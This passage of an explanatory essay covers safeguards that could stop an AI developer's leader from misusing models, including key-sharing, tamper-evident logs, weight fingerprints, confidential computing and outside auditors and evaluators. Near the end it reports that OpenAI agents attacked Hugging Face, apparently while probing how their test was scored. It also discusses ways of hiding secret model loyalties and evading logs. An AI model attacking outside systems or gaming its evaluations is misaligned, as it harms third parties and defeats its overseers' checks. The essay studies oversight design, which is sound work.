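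Sky Mavis responded by increasing the number of validators to 11, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That helps only if other organizations run them and the threshold rises too. If one company ran 60 of 100 validators and the rule required 51, it could still act alone. Sky Mavis also planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals, which might have prevented this theft even with the old permission in place.

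### Three signers and one screen at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed this theft to North Korea as well. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps offline for safety. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to sign any transfer from the wallet.

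Unlike Sky Mavis, Bybit kept control of its keys. Its signers used a web interface from a supplier, Safe. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface, so the signers saw a routine internal transfer when they were signing a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

Bybit (2025) said two outside security firms had found no sign of intrusion into its own systems. Bybit had an obvious reason to publicize this finding, but DL News reported that Safe confirmed it.

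It is less clear how much the signers were at fault. Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis told *Communications of the ACM* (in "Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft") that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers trusted the interface, but add that the details weren't in a form people can easily read. Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking transaction a month earlier, so even a signer who looked closely might have accepted this one.

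The signers had separate keys, but they relied on the same supplier's interface to see what they were signing. A fourth or fifth signer using that interface would have added little protection. Auditors had examined the software that controlled the wallet but not the interface, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) compares this with European payment rules, under which a customer's approval code is valid only for one amount and one payee. It proposes that independent signers work out the effects of the exact data they are about to sign, instead of trusting a display. It also proposes a separate approval process for operations that replace a wallet's controlling software. Rivas and colleagues suggest simpler wallet software, with fewer powers to misuse and more readable requests.

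A senior insider who controls an AI developer's approval tool could exploit the same weakness without bribing or threatening any keyholder. The insider could show the keyholders a request to move a test file when they are actually approving the release of the weights.

### What decides whether a scheme binds a leader?

| Question | Where the problem appeared | An answer that would limit a chief executive |
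|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the holders? | Both missile officers answer to the same commander | Someone the chief executive can't dismiss appoints enough holders to block a release |
| Who can change the threshold? | A committee, not the officers, approves changes to the root key policy | Changing the rule takes at least as many approvals as using the key, including outside ones |
| Who supplies the screen? | Bybit's signers all relied on one supplier's interface | Outside holders check the request on equipment the company doesn't control |
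| Does an emergency route avoid the holders? | PTI may drill the deposit boxes | In an emergency, staff can shut the system down but can't release anything |

One weakness in a multi-party approval system can make its other protections worthless. A company could appoint five distinguished outsiders as approvers and give them separate equipment, but if the security chief can lower the requirement from five of seven approvals to one of seven, the chief executive needs to persuade only the security chief.

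The number of outsiders matters as well as their independence. To stop a leader from acting with insiders alone, the company must have fewer than m insiders among the holders. A three-of-seven scheme can therefore include at most two insiders and needs at least five outsiders, while a five-of-seven scheme needs only three outsiders. A company can also require an outsider's approval in addition to the internal ones, as the fictional developer did.

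Outside holders may be slow to respond, lose their keys, or refuse a request for bad reasons, and a foreign intelligence service might find them easier to approach than employees behind a security desk. They also can't judge a technical request without help, and if the chief executive's staff provide all the help, the holders face much the same problem as Bybit's signers. So they need an independent adviser, or requests simple enough to check unaided.

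### Keys at AI developers

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it used two-party authorization for access to model weights. This was one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the environments where it kept the weights. As an illustration, if a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 100 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic acknowledged in the accompanying report that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

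Two-party authorization should make it much harder for one engineer to steal the weights. Against a chief executive, it has the same limitation as the nuclear rule unless someone other than the executive appoints one of the two parties. The limit on outgoing data helps even when two employees conspire, but its protection also depends on who can raise it.

Developers also can't protect weights the way PTI protects the root key. An HSM can sign a file without revealing its key, and PTI needs the root key only a few times a year. A model's weights have to be available in usable form all day, often on thousands of machines, and researchers need them too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that building large language models takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. It describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has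 access and how they use it, and looks for access it can remove.

Keys can therefore protect a stored copy of the weights or control whether it is sent elsewhere, but they can't protect a model that is already running. A chief executive needs only permission to send requests to a running model to misuse it.

Confidential computing is meant to reduce the number of people who can reach weights while they are in use. The processor isolates part of its memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights arrive encrypted. The hardware then produces attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software are running. If the evidence matches what the model's owner has approved, a separate service releases the decryption key, and the weights become readable only inside the protected area.

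AI companies have begun to work with this technology. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for running models with it. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, says the paper came from a research collaboration, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic runs all its models this way. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to stop everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and answers while the model runs. That protects customers from the company's insiders, which is a different goal from protecting the public against a leader who misuses the model. If nobody at the company can read the prompts, a leader's harmful requests may also be hidden.

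The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch services of this general kind by mid-2027. This is one person's forecast, but commercial demand for privacy could lead developers to build weight protections that they might not otherwise have paid for.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current confidential computing wasn't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the model's computing internally, and accept only a few commands. The module is still a proposal. It would apply the idea of an HSM to a whole model, and would need far more computing power than an HSM uses to sign a file.

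With either confidential computing or a secure weight module, a program can read the weights only if it is on an approved list, so the company could require multi-party approval to add a program to that list. This would be more useful than having outside keyholders approve every load of the model, which happens thousands of times a day. They would instead approve new software perhaps once a week, after an independent reviewer had checked that the fingerprint on the request matched the software they had reviewed. An approved program could still give a chief executive harmful answers, so the reviewer would also have to check that it enforces the developer's limits on use.

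Outside approval is practical for rare acts, such as sending a copy of the weights outside the company. For daily research, it would cause so many delays that staff would ask for exceptions, and each exception would give a senior insider another way to bypass the keys.

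## Can tampering be made visible when it cannot be prevented?

Outside approval would be too slow for everyday changes, so an AI developer may have to settle for tamper evidence, which makes alteration detectable but not impossible. Anyone can break the seal on a medicine bottle, for example, but the next person to pick up the bottle will notice.

Anyone can edit a computer file without leaving a mark on the disk. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) contrasted such files with a scientist's lab notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to replace without leaving signs. They wanted to fix a document's date so firmly that even a dishonest time-stamping company couldn't change it.

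### Fingerprints and chains

Their method relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as a fingerprint of the data. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or all of a model's weights. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

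Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the document, so Haber and Stornetta's clients could have a document dated without showing it to anyone. An outsider could still guess a short, predictable entry and hash the guess to check it. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

One hash protects one file. To protect a log, a program can link the entries in a chain:

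1. The program hashes the first entry to get fingerprint 1.
2. It joins fingerprint 1 to the second entry and hashes them together to get fingerprint 2.
3. It joins fingerprint 2 to the third entry and hashes them to get fingerprint 3, and so on.

Fingerprint 3 depends on all three entries, so a change to the first entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who has kept only the latest fingerprint can check the whole log by recalculating the chain and comparing the result with the fingerprint they kept.

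Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used a hash chain to protect audit logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere and uses it to authenticate each log entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over at noon finds only the noon key and can't forge the morning's entries. The attacker can delete them, but the trusted machine will discover this when the two machines next communicate. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout.

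### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain takes a lot of data. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a chain. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes because it used a Merkle tree.

To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Suppose a log has entries 1 to 8, and an auditor who already has the root wants proof that entry 3 is in the log:

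1. The auditor hashes entry 3.
2. The log's operator supplies the hash of entry 4. The auditor joins the two and hashes them, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
3. The operator supplies the hash for entries 1 and 2, and the auditor calculates the hash for entries 1 to 4.
4. The operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the auditor calculates the root.

If the result matches the auditor's root, entry 3 is in the log. The proof took three hashes because the log has 2³ = 8 entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash. A proof for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

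Crosby and Wallach also showed how an operator can prove that today's log still contains everything in last week's. The operator supplies enough hashes for the auditor to calculate both the old root and the new one from the same tree. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so computing power was not much of an obstacle even in 2009.

### Why a chain needs witnesses

Suppose the fictional developer's log administrator wants to change entry 400 in a chain of 1,000. The administrator edits the entry and recalculates the 601 fingerprints from there to the end, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. If the company signs its fingerprints, an administrator with the signing key can sign the new ones too. The new chain is consistent, so an auditor who sees only that copy can't tell that it was altered. Erasing old keys, as Schneier and Kelsey proposed, doesn't help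 against someone who ran the machine from the start and could have kept a copy of the first key.

Suppose an outside law firm received fingerprint 700 last week. The administrator can't change entry 400 without changing fingerprint 700, so anyone who compares the company's copy with the law firm's will discover the edit. The administrator can still rewrite entries 701 to 1,000. More frequent deliveries reduce how much history an insider can rewrite, and a company that sends out a fingerprint every hour leaves at most the last hour exposed.

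An outside witness needs to store only a few bytes and never has to read the log, so a company with secrets should find the arrangement acceptable. Publishing a hash also works. Surety, which Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a weekly hash in *The New York Times* in 1995. Surety would have had to replace old newspapers in libraries around the world to rewrite its records unnoticed.

The witnesses must be hard to corrupt as a group. Haber and Stornetta saw that, in their chained scheme, a dishonest company could still prepare a false chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described a collusion attack on their work.

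Haber and Stornetta's second scheme uses the document's own hash to choose the witnesses. If 10% of the possible witnesses are dishonest and the hash picks ten, a forger would have to try about ten billion versions of the document, on average, to find one whose hash picks ten dishonest witnesses. A chief executive who could choose the witnesses personally could pick ten dishonest ones without this search.

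A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log and show them to different witnesses. Witnesses therefore have to compare the fingerprints they receive, or the operator has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and they stress that someone has to examine the log regularly. Giving fingerprints to a law firm offers no protection if the firm files them and nobody ever compares them with anything.

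### What a perfect log can miss

Witnesses make it hard to change an entry after someone has written it, but they don't help with events that no one recorded. An insider who uses a computer that has no logging, or a copy of the weights that the company has lost track of, leaves the chain intact.

The entries may also be false from the start. If the identity administrator acts through a colleague's account, the chain permanently preserves the colleague's name. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place. A false entry in a tamper-evident log may be more damaging than one in an ordinary log, because investigators are more likely to believe it.

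An insider can also switch off logging. A company can make this visible by having the system write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that a gap shows logging has stopped. Schneier and Kelsey's design ends each log with a closing record, so a log without one looks suspicious. But if an insider turns off logging for only one type of event, such as requests to an unrestricted model, the every-minute entries continue and don't reveal the change.

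Deletion is harder to judge because companies have good reasons to delete old logs. Fingerprints held outside the company could have shown that entries were missing after Nickolas Sharp shortened Ubiquiti's log retention. Crosby and Wallach's system lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. But if a chief executive has approved a shorter retention period, the deletion follows the rule. The witnesses should therefore also receive a fingerprint of the retention rule, and someone should have to explain any change to the rule.

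### How public logs exposed Symantec

The main working example of tamper evidence protects the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. A trusted authority could generally issue a certificate for any address, even if the address's owner had never heard of that authority. Someone with a false certificate for the bank could impersonate its site.

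Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that the system uses Merkle trees of the kind Crosby and Wallach described. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021) describes how the system is meant to deal with unrecorded events. Browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log everything they issue. An authority could still secretly sign a false certificate, but those browsers would reject it.

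On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found it through public logs. Google's Chrome browser had required certificates of this kind to be logged since January. The certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for only one day. Google announced the discovery four days after the certificate was issued.

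Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorized test certificates. Google found more in a few minutes using only the logs, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

That requirement may have helped expose the next problem. On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted an analysis of the logs that identified about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates under Symantec's name. Symantec said in its account, *Issue T*, that its software had flagged these certificates but that CrossCert's managers had authorized staff to override the flags.

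This was management override, and Symantec's internal logs had recorded it. But *CA/Symantec Issues*, an investigation by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, found that Symantec had no process for reviewing the logs of overridden flags. CrossCert's audits hadn't caught the problem either. The latest audit covered only some of the systems CrossCert could issue from, to save money, and all 127 certificates dated from outside the audited year. The investigation began only after an outsider read the public logs, although the internal logs held more detail about the overrides.

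In March 2017, Google's engineers proposed gradually withdrawing trust from all of Symantec's existing certificates. CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017) quotes a report that the engineers believed Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, and says Symantec strongly objected. Mozilla confirmed only the 127 from CrossCert. The larger figure seems to include every certificate from Symantec's four partners, whose checks Google no longer trusted, even certificates that nobody had shown to be wrong.

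Symantec couldn't overrule the browser makers. In *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Google said Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates starting in April 2018 and all certificates issued from its old infrastructure starting in October. Mozilla planned similar dates for Firefox. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

The logs supplied the evidence, but Symantec lost its position because Google and Mozilla could make their browsers reject its certificates. Google was also unusually well placed to notice and respond, because it owned the address on the first false certificate, ran one of the logs that recorded it, and made one of those browsers. The owner of a small online shop might never have checked the logs. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* says that such a system makes wrong certificates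 detectable "at least in principle", and illustrates the difficulty using the example of writing on the moon that nobody is looking at.

The response was also slow. The last step in Google's schedule came 21 months after Ayer's post, because so many websites needed time to replace their certificates. The delay was tolerable because the certificates that started both investigations came from tests, and there was little sign that anyone had used them for an attack.

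### Fingerprints of models and software

Forethought proposes taking a hash of a model's weights immediately after training, saving copies in several safe places, and checking regularly that the weights still match it. A chief executive who secretly retrains the model can't also replace every copy of the hash if the copies are stored outside their control.

A matching fingerprint shows that the weights haven't changed since the fingerprint was taken, but they may already have been compromised by then. If the training team had already built in a secret loyalty to the chief executive, the fingerprint would match every day, and the checks would make the tampered model harder to repair. Forethought therefore also wants auditors to search for hidden loyalties with access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its history of changes. The fingerprint makes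 such an audit more useful because it can show that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

Removing all of a model's refusals and correcting one rounding error both produce a completely new hash, so a different fingerprint reveals very little about what changed. Developers fine-tune their models constantly, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every change. A better design would record each version in a witnessed log, with its fingerprint, its purpose, the version it came from and the people who approved it. An outside auditor could then concentrate on versions in use that have no entry or no convincing purpose. The entry should also cover the system prompt and classifiers, which a fingerprint of the weights leaves out.

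Public logs of software releases apply the same idea to programs. Laurie and colleagues describe Certificate Transparency as a general mechanism that could log other kinds of data. The Go programming language has a public log of hashes for the shared code that its users download, and its tools check new downloads against the log by default. This makes it hard to give one user a special version that nobody else can see. At an AI developer, a release log could expose a version of the monitoring software that exempted one executive, much as FTX's software exempted Alameda. The log would show only that another version existed, so someone with access to the code would have to find out how it differed.

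Anyone who checks a fingerprint also has to know that it came from the machine doing the work. A dishonest leader could show auditors a clean copy of the model and run an altered one on another machine. Attestation by the machine's hardware makes this substitution harder. Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines attestation with a public log. Apple says its devices send AI requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in the log. As with certificates, unlisted software may exist, but the devices won't send requests to servers running it.

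That protects Apple's customers because their own devices do the checking. When a chief executive uses an unrestricted model inside the company, no customer's device is involved, and the company could accept whatever evidence it liked from its own servers. An outside auditor would have to receive the attestations directly, along with a reliable list of every machine able to run the model. If the list omitted even a few hundred processors, the misuse could take place on those and go unrecorded.

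### When is evidence as good as prevention?

Recording changes usually disrupts work less than requiring approval for them. A log can record thousands of changes a day without delaying any of them, while each request for multi-party approval interrupts somebody. Evidence is also harder to remove than an approval requirement. A chief executive who removes a second approver today can act alone tomorrow, but can't recall the log fingerprints that witnesses received last month. The witnesses would also notice if new fingerprints stopped arriving.

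The main disadvantage is that evidence of tampering helps only if fear of punishment deters the insider or someone responds in time to limit the harm. Suppose an executive could gain $10 million by misusing a model and regards prison as equivalent to losing $50 million. A 10% chance of prison has an expected cost of $5 million, so a purely calculating executive would go ahead. If a witnessed log raised the chance to 30%, the expected cost would be $15 million, and the executive would not go ahead. Real executives may not calculate so carefully, and in the fraud cases some went ahead despite the risk of prison.

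Evidence of tampering may not deter an insider if success would put them beyond punishment. Suppose a leader's attempt to seize control of a state has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, no court can try the leader, however good the evidence is. The leader faces punishment only in the 40% of cases where the attempt fails. If a failed attempt would be obvious anyway, a log that identifies the culprit afterwards doesn't increase the chance of punishment. The log would deter the leader only if it made failure more likely by warning someone early enough to intervene.

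| Misconduct | Can anyone undo the harm? | What would evidence add? |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts | Partly, over months or years | A lot, if someone outside reads it |
| Shorter log retention | Yes, until the system deletes the logs | A lot, if the warning comes first |
| A secret loyalty in a new model | Probably, before the model is widely used | A lot before release, much less later |
| Theft of the weights | No, once a copy is out of reach | Some deterrence, if the thief expects to be caught |
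| Seizure of a state | Perhaps not | Very little after it succeeds |

The speed of an act can affect which row's answer fits it. In the earlier illustration, a limit on outgoing data meant that copying a model's weights took 100 days, so a witness who checked the transfer log every day could have the copying stopped with about 99% of the weights still inside. Without the limit, the theft might take an afternoon, and the same daily check would only provide evidence for prosecuting the thief afterward.

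To estimate in advance whether evidence of tampering would come early enough to prevent harm, a developer can add the time an outsider would need to notice an act to the time needed to stop it. If the total is shorter than the time the harm takes, and the outsider has the power to intervene, evidence can largely substitute for prevention. Releasing the weights or giving one person access to an unrestricted model will often cause harm before an outsider can stop it, so those acts need a barrier as well as a record.

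## Which safeguards can sit beyond a leader's reach?

An outside witness can notice that a log entry is missing, but someone must be able to act on the warning. If the chief executive chose that person, pays them or decides what they see, the safeguard may still be within the chief executive's reach.

### Four tests of independence

Four questions show how far a safeguard depends on the leader it should restrain:

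1. Who appoints and dismisses the people who run it?
2. Who pays them?
3. Does their information pass through the people they check?
4. Can they stop anything?

Few safeguards do well on all four. WorldCom's internal auditors answered to the finance chief, but they could read the ledger themselves. Wirecard's managers had no authority over EY's staff, but EY relied partly on documents that Wirecard supplied. Andrew Ayer, who found the suspicious Symantec certificates, didn't depend on Symantec, but only the browser makers could make those certificates useless.

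A safeguard that is strong in one respect can still fail because it is weak in another. Suppose a regulator learns of 20% of a leader's harmful acts, is willing to intervene in 90% of those cases, and succeeds in 90% of its interventions. It stops 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%, of the acts. If it were always willing to intervene, it would stop only 18%, but if it instead learned of twice as many acts, it would stop about 32%.

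| Safeguard | Who appoints the people? | Who pays them? | Where do they get information? | What can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or audit committee | Shareholders or trustees | The company | Mostly from managers | Almost anything, by dismissing the chief executive |
| Paid outside auditor | Its own firm, which the company usually hires | The company | Mostly from the company | Nothing directly |
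| Embedded evaluator | Its own organization, which the company invites in | Depends on the agreement | From company systems, within agreed limits | Nothing directly |
| Cloud provider | Its own managers | The developer, as a customer | From its own machines | Computing on those machines |
| Regulator | The government | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | From company reports and any inspections | Whatever the law allows |
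| Protected whistleblower | The company | The company | From their own work | Nothing directly |

### Boards and the White House accord

A board has more legal power over a chief executive than anyone else in the table, but it may be unable to use it, as OpenAI's directors found when the staff revolted in 2023. Pressure can also come from outside the company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board directly. A founder who controls most of the votes can replace the directors.

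The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives boards a larger role in AI safety. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. At WorldCom, the audit committee gave Cynthia Cooper someone above the finance chief to tell. A board committee with its own route to the auditor could serve the same purpose in AI safety.

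However, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a chief executive who dropped the auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. Embarrassment may still have some effect, because companies have since publicly cited the accord as a reason for letting outsiders in. That makes it harder to withdraw quietly, but it would not stop a leader who no longer cared about the company's reputation.

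### Who should choose the auditor?

An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than the accord by requiring annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A chief executive can't cancel a legally required audit, but the requirement alone doesn't stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. That is why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had independent directors choose a company's financial auditor.

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI developers. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

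That condition protects an evaluator's current fee, but an evaluator who reports a serious problem might still lose next year's contract. The draft also set no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic has since promised proposals to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient auditor, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

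Under a stronger rule, a public body would assign each auditor for a fixed term and pay it from a fee on all developers. The chief executive could then neither choose the auditor nor threaten to end its contract. The auditor would still need information from the company, and it might know less about the company's systems than an auditor the company had chosen on merit.

### Evaluators inside the company

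An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can watch models during training and internal use, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators with access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The first six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

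METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access and says only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

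OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The other three organizations will look for dangerous behavior, study the models' internal workings and examine OpenAI's own safety tests. Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

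OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and it can interview only employees OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavorable.

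Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised.

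Letting a company choose the interviewees is a serious weakness when the question is how a leader behaves, though it may be reasonable for questions about a model's behavior, which some employees know far more about than others. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 technical staff know that the chief executive has private access to an unrestricted model. Ten interviewees chosen at random would include at least one of those 20 about 66% of the time, but the company could choose ten who didn't know.

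Neither program seems aimed mainly at executives. Apollo will test whether models subvert their safeguards, but a leader could use an obedient model for a harmful purpose without the model subverting anything. METR has a broader right to assess Anthropic's safety practices, which could cover such misuse if METR chose to look for it and had access to the relevant records.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred six to none. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another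 security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Adding more people would easily fix the shortage Krell describes, but the evaluators would still have less authority than bank examiners, because Anthropic and OpenAI let them in by choice and a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### What could outsiders see after the Hugging Face attack?

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. They published their reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI cooperated with the investigation and had no obvious reason to stop outsiders from finding out what had gone wrong.

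Even so, OpenAI's outside investigators struggled to get the full dataset and couldn't query the model involved, according to a Hindustan Times opinion article by Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge. Shora doesn't distinguish METR's access from Redwood's or explain why access was limited, so her account doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything.

The limits affect some findings more than others. METR could use records to count the agents involved, and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the software scored their test. Records of the agents' reasoning can support that conclusion, but the most direct check would be to rerun the task with the scoring changed and see whether the model behaved differently. Investigators who can't query the model have to ask its developer to run that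 test, or do without it.

OpenAI's agents had no authority over what METR received. An investigation of OpenAI's leaders would be harder, because they could decide which records to hand over. Employees might also hesitate to help, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who said the company cited his communications with METR as the reason. It would be better if investigators received copies of the logs continuously, starting before anyone knew there would be an investigation.

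### Could a cloud provider pull the plug?

Many AI developers rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud provider hires its own staff and can switch off its machines even if the developer's chief executive objects. Unlike an auditor, it could act on a warning itself.

However, the provider would have difficulty knowing when to act. It can see how many processors a developer uses and when, but a burst of activity at night could be a secret project or an ordinary training run. Its contracts and security design may prevent it from seeing what the model is doing, and confidential computing would make that even harder.

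The provider also has reasons not to interfere. The developer is a large customer, and the three cloud companies named above have all invested in leading AI developers. Switching off the machines could cut off hospitals and businesses that use the same model. A provider is therefore more likely to act on a court order or an agreed signal, such as a machine failing to prove that it is running approved software, than on its own suspicion. This safeguard doesn't apply to data centers that the developer owns.

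Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that no leader can remove alone, mainly with government customers in mind. For example, an AI developer could supply a model that refuses to help a head of state with a coup. The head of state couldn't change that model, but the developer's chief executive might be able to, so the same terms give much less protection against the developer.

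### Regulators and the draft federal bill

Governments can set rules that no company can repeal, and they can stop a model entirely. On 12 June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Officials evidently had the power to act, but they used a tool that Congress hadn't designed for AI safety. Restricting outside access also wouldn't necessarily stop a chief executive from using a model inside the company.

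Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have created a dedicated power to stop dangerous models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The draft barred other federal agencies from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use.

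Under further conditions that Wiblin describes, the commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally, and the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the regulator's view. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again, so stopping a model for a year would take nine orders.

The draft addresses dangerous models better than dangerous leaders. A chief executive who used an unrestricted model to plan a seizure of power might keep it under full control and never use it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government might then have no grounds for an order, however strong its evidence of the plan.

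The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Wiblin found it unclear whether states would keep any power to halt a model, because a clause on the subject wasn't connected to the part of the text that overrides state law. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It also said it would reconsider the thresholds for blocking a model.

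Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals also include government authority to block unsafe models and risk assessments before a company uses an advanced model internally. Assessments before internal use are particularly relevant here because a leader could misuse a model long before its release.

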